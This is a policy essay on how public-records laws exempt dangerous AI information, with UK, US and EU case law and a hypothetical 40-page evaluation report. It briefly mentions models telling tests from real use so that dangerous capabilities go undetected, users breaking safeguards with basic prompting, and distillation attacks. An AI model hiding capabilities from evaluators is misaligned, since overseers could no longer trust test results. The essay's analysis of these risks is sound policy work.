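# Categorical and case-by-case exemptions for dangerous AI information

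## The two ways of exempting dangerous information

Laws on public records and on artificial intelligence (AI) require governments and companies to disclose some information. The same laws let them withhold information that could help someone do harm, such as a method for making a pathogen more dangerous or the details of an unfixed software flaw. An exemption is a rule that permits or requires a holder to withhold information it would otherwise have to disclose.

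Lawmakers write exemptions in two ways. A categorical exemption covers all information in a defined class, and nobody has to show that releasing a particular item would do harm. A case-by-case exemption applies only after someone has judged whether releasing the particular item would do harm, whether the public interest favours release anyway, or both. Some laws, including California's law on the most capable AI models, use both kinds of exemption. The distinction is older than AI policy, and the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 is a useful example because it contains every combination of the harm and public-interest tests.

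### Publishing, reporting and answering requests

A disclosure regime is a set of rules that requires someone to publish information, report it to a government, or release it on request. A duty to publish makes information available to everyone at once, without a request. The UK Act, for instance, requires public authorities to maintain a publication scheme and to publish information in line with it. A duty to report sends information only to officials. Laws in California and New York require AI developers to report critical safety incidents, a defined set of serious AI events. The question is then whether officials may withhold those reports from everyone else.

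Under a right to request, disclosure starts when someone asks for information. According to the Home Office's notes to the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, an applicant has a right to know whether an authority holds the information and, if it does, to receive it. The applicant does not have to give a reason or live in the UK, and the authority normally has 20 working days to answer.

A report that a developer must submit to a government becomes a government record. A journalist can then request it, and the government must release it unless an exemption applies. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates the UK Act, and its guide for officials, *The public interest test*, states that a release to one applicant is in effect a release to the world. The applicant's identity and motives generally don't matter, so an authority cannot use the Act to give a microbiologist a page that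 it would refuse to other applicants.

### Must the holder show harm, and can the public interest override?

People often treat these two questions as one. A harm test requires the holder to show that releasing the particular information would, or would be likely to, damage an interest that the exemption protects, such as defence. In a public interest test, the holder weighs the public value of release against the value of withholding. Where this second test applies, section 2 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* allows withholding only if the public interest in keeping the exemption outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so the holder must release the information if the two are equal.

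UK lawyers call an exemption "class-based" if it has no harm test and "prejudice-based" if it has one. They call an exemption "absolute" if the public interest cannot override it and "qualified" if it can.

| | Absolute: no public interest override | Qualified: the public interest can override |
|---|---|---|
| **Class-based: no need to show harm** | Section 23: information from or about the security bodies | Section 35: the making of government policy |
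| **The holder must show harm** | Section 36, but only for information that the House of Commons or House of Lords holds: harm to the conduct of public affairs | Section 24: national security. Section 26: defence. Section 43(2): commercial interests |

Section 23, *Information supplied by, or relating to, bodies dealing with security matters*, is a purely categorical exemption. It covers any information that was supplied, directly or indirectly, by a listed body, such as the Security Service or the Secret Intelligence Service, or that relates to one. A department has to establish only where the information came from or what it concerns. The ICO interprets "relates to" broadly in *Section 23* and confirms that the exemption applies even if release would not harm those bodies' work.

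By contrast, section 24 covers only information outside section 23, and only where an exemption is "required for the purposes of safeguarding national security". In *Section 24*, the ICO interprets "required" to mean reasonably necessary. A connection with national security is not enough; the holder needs a clear basis for arguing that disclosure would have an adverse effect. Section 24 therefore works as a harm test, although it does not use the word "prejudice" and the ICO's *The prejudice test* does not list it among the prejudice-based exemptions. The holder must then apply the public interest test.

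Section 35 combines the categorical and case-by-case approaches. Its scope is categorical, because any information that relates to the making of policy falls within it, however bland the content. But the decision to withhold is made case by case. The ICO, in *Section 35*, finds no automatic public interest in withholding such information, so the department must still look at what the document contains and what its release would do.

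The remaining cell, an exemption that requires harm but has no public interest test, is unusual. Section 36 protects the effective conduct of public affairs. Except for statistics, it applies only if, in a designated person's reasonable opinion, disclosure would cause harm or would be likely to, according to the ICO's *Section 36*. Most authorities must then apply a public interest test, but the two Houses of Parliament do not, so whether an exemption requires harm is independent of whether the public interest can override it.

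The confusion between them has a respectable source. In *The exemptions*, Birkinshaw (2010) counts seventeen class-based exemptions in the Act and eight absolute ones, so at least nine of the class-based exemptions must be open to override, but also describes disclosing any document within a class as damaging in itself. The Department for Education and Skills similarly argued before the Information Tribunal that Parliament, by creating the class, had accepted that any disclosure from it did some damage to the public interest. The Tribunal rejected this argument in 2007, holding that membership of the class only obliges the authority to examine the balance. The High Court approved that approach the following year.

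The disagreement matters because, if membership of a class implies harm, every public interest test starts out favouring secrecy. The Tribunal's reading seems better for section 35, where Parliament kept the public interest test, while Birkinshaw's description suits section 23, where Parliament removed it. Even the ICO allows one exception among the qualified class exemptions, for legally privileged advice, because disclosing any of it threatens the principle of privilege.

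The subject matter does not determine which cell a lawmaker chooses. The UK's separate rules on environmental information include some exceptions with a harm test and some without, and both kinds are subject to the public interest test, according to the ICO's *How exceptions and the public interest test work*. Countries have also treated national security differently. The *Comparative Table of Exceptions* covers nine national laws as they stood in the early 2000s. Pakistan's law exempted records relating to its defence forces with no harm test, while the laws of India, Japan and South Africa each required some risk or expectation of harm. The United States exempted whatever officials had properly classified under an executive order.

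### The AI information at stake

Much of the sensitive information about AI is in evaluation reports, which record what a model could do in tests of dangerous capabilities and how well its safeguards worked. Other sensitive information is in incident reports, security plans and the rules that governments write for their own testers.

| Information | Who needs it for oversight | Who could misuse it |
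|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Legislators and the public, to judge whether a model should be on the market | An attacker choosing which model to use |
| Test methods | Outside scientists, to check whether the tests were hard enough | A developer who wants a model to pass without being safe |
| Hazardous transcripts | Vetted specialists, to confirm what the model really gave away | Someone trying to build a weapon or mount a cyberattack |
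| Weaknesses in safeguards | The developer, regulators and other evaluators | Users who want to get past the safeguards |
| Incident reports | Regulators, other developers and the people affected | Imitators, and rivals looking for trade secrets |
| Security of model weights | Security agencies and auditors | Thieves, including foreign states |
| Governments' own testing rules | Parliaments, courts and the companies under test | Developers and foreign states looking for what the tests miss |

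Capability results have the strongest claim to publication. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Voters and legislators can hardly judge such releases without knowing that. Practice has moved towards openness about these results, at least in the UK. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the government's AI Safety Institute identified the five models in its first published test results only by colour names. A minister later told the UK Parliament that the body would become the AI Security Institute. By spring 2026 the renamed institute was identifying models publicly, announcing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete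 one of its multi-step cyberattack simulations from end to end.

Test methods are a harder case to judge. The AI Safety Institute (2024) kept the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". The concern may be that the company being tested could train a model on the questions. But Bengio and colleagues found that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Outsiders have little reason to trust a reassuring result if they cannot see how the testers guarded against this, so secrecy about methods does more harm than it did when models were less capable.

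In transcripts and information about safeguards, the danger is in the detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a developer might show an outside evaluator into minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels. For test results, the minimal level is a bare assurance, such as a yes or no on whether the developer's own findings agree with the evaluator's. The substantial level adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. Only the comprehensive level includes full reports and transcripts, which might expose information about specific pathogens, ways of drawing more out of a model, or flaws in its safeguards. These levels are meant for vetted evaluators, and publishing the same material would be riskier. The conclusions are much safer to publish than the detail behind them. In 2024, for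 example, the AI Safety Institute announced that users had broken the safeguards of language models immediately with basic prompting, but it did not give the prompts.

The same split is possible for incidents and for the security of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Auditors need to know whether the protection works, but details of how it works would help a thief. The ICO's *Section 24* guidance on cyber security describes a precedent from outside AI. When asked about lost and stolen computer equipment, the House of Commons released some of the information and withheld technical details such as the names of its IT systems.

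Governments' own testing rules raise a further problem because they may bind people who cannot read them. A UK tribunal considered this problem in *Kalman*, a case about secret government directives on searching airline passengers. According to the ICO, the tribunal accepted that the public has an interest in seeing the source of its legal obligations, but found that the interest in preventing attacks on aircraft outweighed this.

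### A 40-page report

An imaginary record makes these choices easier to compare. A government testing body, part of a UK department as the AI Security Institute is, has examined how far a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its evaluation report has 40 pages:

- pages 1 to 6: headline results, and the decisions that officials took on them
- pages 7 to 20: the test method
- pages 21 to 32: hazardous transcripts of the model's answers
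- pages 33 to 37: weaknesses in the model's safeguards
- pages 38 to 40: correspondence with the developer

A member of Parliament who suspects that ministers approved a dangerous model too easily needs the first 6 pages. A biologist who doubts the results needs the 14 pages of method and probably some of the transcripts. Someone who wants the weapon would turn to the 12 pages of transcripts, then search the 5 pages on safeguards for a way to get more information.

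How UK law treats the report depends heavily on which exemption the department can claim. If the Security Service had supplied a passage, section 23 would exempt that passage without any argument about harm. This is a realistic possibility, since the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that the Institute's findings feed into its daily work with national security partners. If ministers had used the report to make policy, the department could apply section 35 to the whole document without going through it line by line, but it would then have to weigh the contents. Once ministers had made their decision, section 35 would no longer protect the background statistics, which may well fill part of the first 6 pages. Under section 24, the department would have to explain how releasing the material could make the country more vulnerable, which looks easy for the transcripts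 but difficult for the headline results.

The department might be able to withhold the developer's letters under either section 41 or section 43(2). Section 41 covers information that someone provided in confidence, and is class-based and absolute. Section 43(2) requires likely harm to commercial interests and then a public interest test. The two are closer than they appear, because the law of confidence also takes the public interest into account, as the Home Office notes point out. Where two qualified exemptions cover the same page, the department can combine the public interest factors under both, following a July 2025 Supreme Court ruling recorded in the ICO's updated *The public interest test*.

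The department has options between releasing all 40 pages and releasing none. In a partial release, it would remove only the exempt parts, which US law calls segregation. Removing a passage is called redaction. Tiered access would give vetted people more than the public gets, for example by showing the method to outside scientists. An embargo would keep information secret until a set date or event, so the department could release the 5 pages on safeguards once the developer had fixed the weaknesses.

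Withholding the whole report would reduce accountability, because the public, a legislature or a court could no longer check the decisions on pages 1 to 6. It might also be overbroad secrecy, which means withholding information whose release would do no harm, or less harm than good. If only the transcripts and the safeguard pages are dangerous, a rule that closes the whole report hides 23 other pages to protect those 17.

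The department that houses the Institute has already had to divide information in this way, on another subject. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) concerns a request for information about the 2024 general election. The department refused two parts of the request under section 24, then released one in full and some of the other while the ICO was investigating. The ICO let it withhold the rest.

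## How categorical exemptions work in public-records law

Under a purely categorical exemption, the department that handled the 2024 election request would not have had to explain what harm disclosure could cause. A legislature, or sometimes a court, defines a class of information, and an agency that receives a request decides only whether the record falls in that class. If the requester sues, a court checks only that the class is legally valid and that the record fits it.

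Many of the best-documented examples come from the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which gives anyone a right to federal agency records unless one of nine exemptions applies.

### Exemption 3 and the statutes behind it

Exemption 3 covers whatever other federal statutes bar agencies from releasing, such as census returns, the locations of archaeological sites and secret data on nuclear weapons. There are hundreds of these statutes, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3*.

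An agency that relies on one of these statutes must pass a two-part test, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption. First, the statute must qualify. It has to deal explicitly with public disclosure. The Endangered Species Act, for example, fails because nothing in it refers to withholding information. The statute must also leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matter. Second, the record must fall within the statute's scope.

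In 2009 Congress added the condition that a statute enacted after 28 October of that year must specifically cite Exemption 3 to qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* attributes the change to widespread concern that exemptions were multiplying and that agencies would withhold information people needed. In 2015 a federal court ruled that immigration officials could not withhold records under a 2014 law on the security of government computer systems, because that law did not cite the exemption. If Congress now wanted to use Exemption 3 to keep AI evaluation reports secret, it would have to include the citation, which would at least make the provision easier for opponents to find in a long bill.

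Once the statute qualifies, the parties have little left to dispute. A federal court in Pennsylvania held in 2008 that Exemption 3 depends on "the nature of the document, not its contents". The First Circuit, a regional appeals court, has held that full review normally ends when the record at least arguably falls within the statute. The agency also does not have to meet the foreseeable-harm standard, which applies to most other exemptions.

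Some of the underlying statutes let officials use judgement. For example, the official in charge of an archaeological site on federal land may release information about it if doing so would serve the statute's purposes and would not put the site at risk. The archaeological statute, not the Freedom of Information Act, governs that choice.

Disputes therefore tend to be about where a class ends, and courts disagree on how to read the statutes. Some interpret them narrowly because the Act favours disclosure, while others give the agency the benefit of the doubt. Two rulings on medical quality-assurance records, in which government health services review their own care, show how much the boundary of a class affects what the public can see. In 1996 a court in Florida allowed the Department of Veterans Affairs to withhold mortality statistics as part of such a class, though patients would very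 probably have wanted them. In 2021 the Second Circuit held that a similar class did not cover an outside report on how the Department of Health and Human Services managed its work. AI evaluation reports resemble these records, since they too contain an institution's candid assessment of danger.

As a check on the system, Congress requires each agency to publish an annual list of the Exemption 3 statutes it used, how often it used each one, and whether a court has upheld the practice. People can see how heavily an agency relies on a class without seeing the records. This check has limits. In 1981 and 2004, a federal court in Washington upheld an agency's use of Exemption 3 without naming the statute involved.

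### How far a broad class can reach

The US Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985) is the standard example of the danger of loose definitions. Between 1953 and 1966 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funded MKULTRA, a research programme on controlling human behaviour with chemical, biological and radiological materials. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers took part. Some gave LSD to people without their knowledge, and at least two people died as a result of the experiments.

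In 1977 a lawyer, John Sims, and a doctor, Sidney Wolfe, requested the programme's grant proposals and contracts and the names of everyone who had done the work. The CIA released the proposals, the contracts and the names of the 59 institutions that had consented to disclosure. It withheld the names of the other 21 institutions and of all the researchers. It relied on a line in a 1947 statute that made its director "responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure".

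The case depended on the meaning of "sources". An appeals court had limited the word to people whose information the CIA could not reasonably have expected to get without promising confidentiality. The Supreme Court rejected that limit and held that a source is anyone who provides, or is engaged to provide, information the agency needs for its foreign intelligence work. It then extended the protection to the 21 institutions, because a knowledgeable observer could often use them to identify the researchers. The director may therefore withhold "superficially innocuous information" if it could help someone identify a source. The Court suggested that the CIA might have reason to conceal even a subscription to an obscure Eastern European technical journal.

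Its main argument was that someone deciding whether to help the CIA cannot know how a judge will later assess the need for secrecy, and that even a small chance of exposure could make sources "close up like a clam". This is a serious argument for protecting future informants, but it fits the people in the case less well. The CIA had funded MKULTRA indirectly, and many of the researchers did not know the agency was involved, so a promise of secrecy cannot have persuaded those researchers to take part.

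Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed that the appeals court's definition was too narrow but called the majority's class "boundless". He thought it would cover newspapers, road maps and telephone books in the CIA's files. He also pointed out that the agency could instead have used Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information. A judge reviewing that claim could have asked whether release would damage national security. The researchers' names had once been classified, but the CIA had declassified them and refused to use Exemption 1 despite the trial court's urging. The broad class let the agency avoid the harm test that Congress had provided for this kind of information.

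Marshall accepted that Congress might sensibly free a carefully defined class from review. The class he proposed covered people who gave information on an express or implied promise of confidentiality, plus anything that would identify them. That seems the better rule, because it would have kept the promises made to real informants while leaving the telephone books open to disclosure.

Before the ruling, a Senate inquiry had already received the complete list of researchers and institutions and had agreed to keep it confidential.

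### Classes that courts make

Judges have also treated whole classes of records as exempt under provisions whose wording seems to require a showing of harm. In the US Supreme Court case *NLRB v. Robbins Tire & Rubber Co* (1978), an employer accused of unfair labour practices had asked the National Labor Relations Board for its witnesses' statements before the hearing. The exemption at issue covered investigatory records only to the extent that producing them would "interfere with enforcement proceedings". Two lower courts ordered the Board to release the statements because it had not shown that this employer was likely to intimidate these witnesses.

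The Supreme Court reversed. Because the exemption referred to "proceedings" in the plural, the Court concluded that judges could decide for a whole kind of proceeding that releasing a certain kind of record would generally interfere with it. Employers can sack witnesses, change their shifts or withhold pay rises, and punishing the employer afterwards does not undo the damage to the case. The Court also worried about delay. A requester can go to court as soon as an agency refuses, then appeal, so requiring agencies to prove harm each time could have held up many hearings.

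Two features kept the class narrow. It had to correspond to a harm that Congress had named, because Congress had amended the exemption in 1974 to stop agencies from withholding everything in an investigatory file. It was also temporary, because the Court guaranteed protection for the statements only until the hearing was over. Justice Powell still thought the class too wide, and would have covered only current employees whose statements were unfavourable to their employer, since the employer has the most power over them.

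Eleven years later the US Supreme Court applied the same approach to weighing public and private interests. *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989) began when journalists asked for the FBI's record of arrests and convictions for a businessman, Medico, whose company had defence contracts and who had allegedly had improper dealings with a corrupt congressman. The Court held that judges may disregard individual circumstances where the balance "characteristically tips in one direction", even though the exemption protected against an "unwarranted invasion of personal privacy", which appears to call for a judgement about each person.

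The Court gave two reasons why the balance favors privacy for compiled criminal records. A private citizen's interest in keeping such a record obscure is always high. The Act counts only the public's interest in knowing what the government is doing, and Medico's record would have revealed almost nothing about that. The Court therefore exempted such records about private citizens as a class, provided the request seeks no official information about an agency.

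Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but not with the rule. He imagined a record showing that a candidate for Congress had been convicted of tax fraud five years earlier, which voters would have good reason to see. The majority's reasoning is also somewhat inconsistent. It justifies a categorical rule for a class where the balance "characteristically" favours secrecy, but elsewhere supposes that this is "always true". Blackmun's example is compatible with the first claim, as an exception, but contradicts the second.

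The European Union's courts have developed a less strict version. The EU's access regulation normally requires an institution to examine the requested documents. But in *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed the European Commission to presume that releasing files from a review of state aid, meaning government support for a company, would undermine its investigations. Under the review's rules, only the state granting the aid had a right to consult the files, and public access would have bypassed that restriction.

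The Court later accepted a similar presumption for cartel files. Unlike the class in *Sims*, these presumptions are rebuttable. According to Lexgo's *The Court of Justice allows the Commission to rely on general presumptions*, a requester may still try to show that the presumption does not hold for a specific document, though this is hard to do without having read it. The Court has resisted extending the approach to everything an institution holds. Agence Europe's *Refusing access to institutions' internal documents* (2011) reported a ruling that the Commission needed specific reasons to refuse internal documents from a merger case it had already closed.

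### Information from companies

Governments get much of what they know about AI models from developers, so the exemption for company information is important. Exemption 4 of the US Act protects trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information. For decades, many courts treated information as confidential only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. Akin Gump's *Confidential Commercial or Financial Information Is Exempt from FOIA* (2019) traces this requirement to an appeals court case, *National Parks*.

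The Supreme Court abandoned that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* in 2019. A newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments from 2005 to 2010. According to Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the department lost in the trial court and chose not to appeal, but a grocers' trade association intervened and appealed in its place. The association lost in the appeals court but won in the Supreme Court. The six-justice majority held that an agency may withhold records that a company keeps secret and that the agency has promised not to disclose, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption*. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required some genuine harm to the company's economic or business interests.

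The Court's decision turned a case-by-case exemption into a nearly categorical one, although the foreseeable-harm standard may restore part of the case-by-case inquiry. The category is unusual because the company and the agency largely decide what belongs to it. If a developer keeps its safety tests private and obtains a promise of secrecy before handing them over, any commercial information in them meets the Court's definition of "confidential", whether or not release would help a competitor.

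Congress has gone further for information about security. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 covers information about weaknesses in systems such as power grids and water supplies. Federal and state records laws do not apply to such information if it is not customarily public and a company voluntarily submits it to the Department of Homeland Security with a statement asking for protection. If the company acted in good faith, nobody may use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. The protection depends on how the government obtained the information, so if a regulator obtains the same facts by its own means, the Act does not protect the regulator's copy.

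The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created a similar class for "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of software vulnerabilities and of ways to defeat security controls. Federal agencies must withhold the indicators that companies share with them under the Act. Because Congress passed the Act after 2009, the text cites Exemption 3. The Act also protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with the government or each other.

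That Act expired at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, in temporary funding bills, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that it has lapsed twice. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the current extension runs out on 11 December 2026 and that banks and utilities are among those asking for renewal until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has refused to allow a long extension unless it also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

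If the Act lapses, information that companies shared before the expiry date stays protected under its terms. Protection for information shared during a gap is less certain. An appeals court in Washington once let an agency withhold export-licensing records even though the relevant statute had lapsed, because Congress plainly wanted them kept confidential and later re-enacted the statute. But a company cannot count on another court doing the same.

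### What classes do well, and where they fail

One argument for exempting whole classes of information is that people share more if they know in advance that the government will keep the information secret. Uncertainty about the 2015 Act provides a rough test. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence on cyber threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one person's impression, and the Act was in force for much of the period. It also doesn't separate the effect of the records exemption from that of the liability protections, which companies may well value more. Still, it suggests that organisations already sharing information may keep doing so despite some doubt about the law.

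The speed of categorical exemptions is easier to demonstrate. An official can identify a witness statement or a cyber threat indicator in minutes, but proving harm in court can take years.

Exempting a whole class of information also lets the legislature judge the danger once, so that officials don't have to judge each item. An official answering a request for a model's transcripts may know nothing about virology and could miss the one dangerous line, or could exaggerate the danger to avoid embarrassment. This benefit depends on defining the class tightly. After *Sims*, the CIA's director had more freedom to decide what to withhold, because almost anything in the agency's files might point to a source.

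Categorical exemptions cover too much because legislators have to define a class by features they can recognise in advance, such as who supplied a document or what type it is, and those features are only loosely connected with danger. The class therefore includes some harmless content, like Marshall's telephone books, and some content whose release would do more good than harm, which may well describe the veterans' mortality statistics.

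Hazardous information can also fall outside a categorical exemption. A US statute protects certain information about dangerous pathogens, and a federal appeals court accepted it as a valid Exemption 3 statute in 2019. But Congress wrote it in 2002 mainly to cover records of which pathogens registered laboratories hold, where the laboratories are and how they secure the pathogens. An AI model's explanation of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is not that kind of record. Similarly, the Supreme Court ruled in *Milner* that an exemption agencies had relied on for years did not cover maps of naval explosives stores. Daniel thinks the 2015 Act's definitions already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wants Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities.

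Legislators can reduce one of these errors by redrawing the boundary, but usually at the price of more of the other.

### The 40-page report as part of a class

Suppose Parliament exempted all evaluation reports on dangerous AI capabilities, on the same absolute terms as section 23. The department holding the imaginary report would only have to decide whether it is an evaluation report. Because it is, all 40 pages would be exempt, and the department could refuse requests without reading the transcripts. The member of Parliament would not get the headline results, and the biologist would not get the description of the method. On appeal, the requester could dispute only what kind of document it is.

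Partial release would not help, because every page would be exempt. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Robbins Tire*, where it said that a duty to release the non-exempt parts of a record does not determine which parts are exempt.

Officials would also have some control over what the class covers. They could make their approval of the model secret by recording it on pages 1 to 6 of the evaluation report instead of in a separate memo, which a requester could ask for. Ministers who wanted to avoid scrutiny would have an obvious reason to put it in the report. An email in which a tester quoted the worst transcript would not be an evaluation report, so the department would need another exemption to withhold it. Parliament could extend the class to anything derived from a report, but that would cover the memo too.

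Other ways of writing the class would produce quite different results:

| The class | Pages closed | What a requester could do |
|---|---|---|
| All evaluation reports | 1 to 40 | Argue that the document is not an evaluation report |
| Hazardous transcripts and unfixed weaknesses in safeguards | 21 to 37 | Request the other 23 pages under the ordinary rules |
| All evaluation reports, until officials decide on the model | 1 to 40 at first, then none | Wait, although the department would then need another exemption for the dangerous pages |
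| All evaluation reports, with a presumption of harm that requesters can rebut | 1 to 40 at first | Argue that the presumption does not hold for pages 1 to 6 |

The US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Reporters Committee* favours the second version. A class is defensible where the balance tips the same way for nearly everything in it. That is plausible for hazardous transcripts, which could help an attacker and reveal little about how officials behaved, but not for the headline results and the decisions based on them, which show what the government did. Even the narrower class would probably also cover transcripts in which the model refused to help or gave useless answers, unless it were defined precisely. Those are the transcripts that could show a doubtful biologist that the safeguards had worked.

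## How case-by-case exemptions work in public-records law

Under a case-by-case exemption, officials would have to sort the transcripts in the hypothetical report, and the skeptical biologist could see those in which the model refused to help. But someone would have to read every transcript, decide what harm its release could do and defend that decision.

To apply a case-by-case exemption, an official identifies the interest it protects, works out how release would damage that interest, and judges how likely the damage is. Many laws then require the official to weigh the damage against the public interest in release. The official must release any part of the record that isn't exempt and, if the requester appeals, justify withholding the rest to a court or regulator. US federal law omits the weighing for most exemptions, while one California exemption consists almost entirely of it.

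### From a 1993 policy to a 2016 statute

The US foreseeable-harm standard began in October 1993, when Attorney General Janet Reno announced that the Department of Justice would defend an agency's use of an exemption in court only if the agency reasonably foresaw harm to an interest the exemption protects. The department's *Applying the "Forseeable Harm" Standard Under Exemption Five* (1994) told officials that they could no longer make withholding decisions "on any categorical basis". For internal advice and drafts, it listed factors to consider, such as whether the agency had already made its decision, how old the information was, and whether any loss of candour would matter.

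According to the guidance, some exemptions already had a harm requirement, including those for classified information and active investigations. The guidance stated that the policy would probably lead to the most releases under exemptions without such a requirement, such as those for internal deliberations, information from confidential sources and reports on banks.

Under the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm a protected interest, or if the law prohibits disclosure. This standard applies to requests made after 30 June 2016. Attorney General John Ashcroft had dropped it in 2001, and Eric Holder restored it in 2009, before Congress made it law. In *Seife v. FDA*, Judge Chin (2022) traces the Act's wording to Holder's memorandum.

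Congress expressly excluded Exemption 3, which covers information that other statutes protect, from the harm test. Congress was targeting agencies that withheld records under discretionary exemptions when release would do no harm. If another statute forbids release, officials have no discretion to misuse, and a harm test would let them override that statute. This reasoning is weaker for statutes that leave officials some choice, such as the one on archaeological sites, but the exclusion covers those too.

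Courts may be creating a second gap. Gary Brown asked the FBI for witnesses' accounts of the 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI redacted many of their descriptions of the attackers. Judge Walker (2025), in *Gary Brown, III v. FBI*, accepted the FBI's explanation that distinctive descriptions could identify the witnesses. The court added that it was "doubtful" the FBI had needed to show any harm, because Congress had exempted information from confidential sources as a class. The court did not need that remark to decide the case, but it concerns one of the exemptions where, according to the 1994 guidance, the standard would lead to the most disclosure. Brown (2025), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to rule that the harm requirement applies in full to that exemption.

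### Showing that release would do harm

The outcome of *Seife* depended on the first step, identifying the protected interest. In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, although its reviewers had unanimously recommended against approval because of deficiencies in the clinical studies. The science writer Charles Seife requested records that included the study reports. The FDA released about 45,000 pages but redacted some of them under Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information.

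The FDA and the manufacturer, Sarepta, argued that the exemption protects confidentiality itself, so every release does harm by ending it. The appeals court rejected this argument because it would mean the 2016 Act added nothing. The court required foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, which restores some of the inquiry that the Supreme Court had removed from Exemption 4 in *Argus Leader*.

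The FDA still won. A Sarepta executive explained how competitors could use the data to shorten their own research, and Seife's expert conceded that the study results had a "small incremental value to competitors". The court did not require anyone to measure the loss, so a company will probably pass this test if it can describe a plausible way for a rival to use its data.

The second step, connecting the harm to the information, was the FBI's main problem in a case that began with a bomb threat. In 2007 an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press employee and sent a suspect a link that installed tracking software on the suspect's computer. After the ruse became public in 2014, the Associated Press and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press requested records about it.

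In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021), the FBI defended its refusals to release records with two paragraphs that covered all its internal deliberations and predicted that disclosure would make staff less candid. Judge Millett noted that the FBI had used almost the same language in 2008, before the harm requirement existed. The court held that an agency must explain how disclosing the particular type of material "would", not just "could", damage its deliberations. The agency may group similar records if it shows the harm for each group.

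The FBI could therefore withhold emails in which its director and senior officials discussed how to answer public criticism, and others about changing its undercover tactics, because the context made clear that these discussions were sensitive. The FBI failed to justify withholding its factual corrections to an inspector general's draft report, or draft slides that described existing policy. The inspector general's drafts were deliberative, but the government also failed to show that releasing them would cause harm.

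Legal systems differ on the third step, how likely the harm must be. The UK Act covers disclosure that "would" cause harm, which the ICO interprets as more likely than not, and disclosure that "would be likely" to cause harm, which the ICO interprets as a real and significant risk that can be below 50%. The European Union's standard comes from *Turco*, a case in which a member of the European Parliament sought a legal opinion on a proposed law on asylum seekers. The Council of the European Union had refused, partly because publicity might make its lawyers less frank. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal and required a risk to be "reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical".

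These standards work better for common harms than for rare disasters. Nobody could show that releasing one transcript would more likely than not cause a biological attack, since almost all its readers would be harmless. An official can meet them only by treating the increased risk of an attack as the harm. Under the UK Act, the severity of a possible attack can then count in the public interest test even if its probability is low.

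### Weighing the public interest

Seife argued that patients and doctors would benefit from seeing the data, but Chin held that the US Act has no exception for disclosures that would serve public health. Once the agency has shown foreseeable harm under Exemption 4, the public value of the information is irrelevant. As an exception, US law does require agencies to weigh personal privacy, including privacy in law-enforcement files, against the public interest in disclosure.

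A British official handling similar commercial information would also have had to weigh the likely damage to the company against the value of knowing why the regulator had overruled its reviewers. The ICO expects officials to base this decision on the actual information and the circumstances at the time, and the official could not have relied on embarrassment as a reason for secrecy.

In *Turco*, the Court of Justice also held that the Council must consider whether an overriding public interest justified disclosure, and thought that openness about legal doubts would make legislation more legitimate. For some subjects, such as public security, EU institutions must show harm to withhold information, but the public interest cannot then override the exemption. The UK Act uses this combination only for the two Houses of Parliament.

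### Releasing the rest

In the US, the duty of partial release applies even when an exemption covers every page, except under Exemption 3. The leading case concerns a report on HSBC, a bank that avoided prosecution over money laundering in 2012 by accepting an independent monitor. *Leopold v. DOJ*, an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes the monitor's 2015 report as a thousand pages long. In 2016 a judge who had read the report in another case ordered its release with redactions to hide employees' names, countries and weaknesses that criminals could exploit. An appeals court reversed that order on grounds unrelated to the Freedom of Information Act.

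Jason Leopold, a journalist, and his employer BuzzFeed then requested the redacted version under the Act. The Department of Justice withheld all of it under Exemption 8, which covers reports on the supervision of banks. Judge Rogers (2024), in *Jason Leopold v. DOJ*, sent the case back because the trial court had merged two questions: whether the exemption covers the report, and whether releasing any part of it would do foreseeable harm. The agency must release any part that would not do foreseeable harm, if it can reasonably separate that part from the rest.

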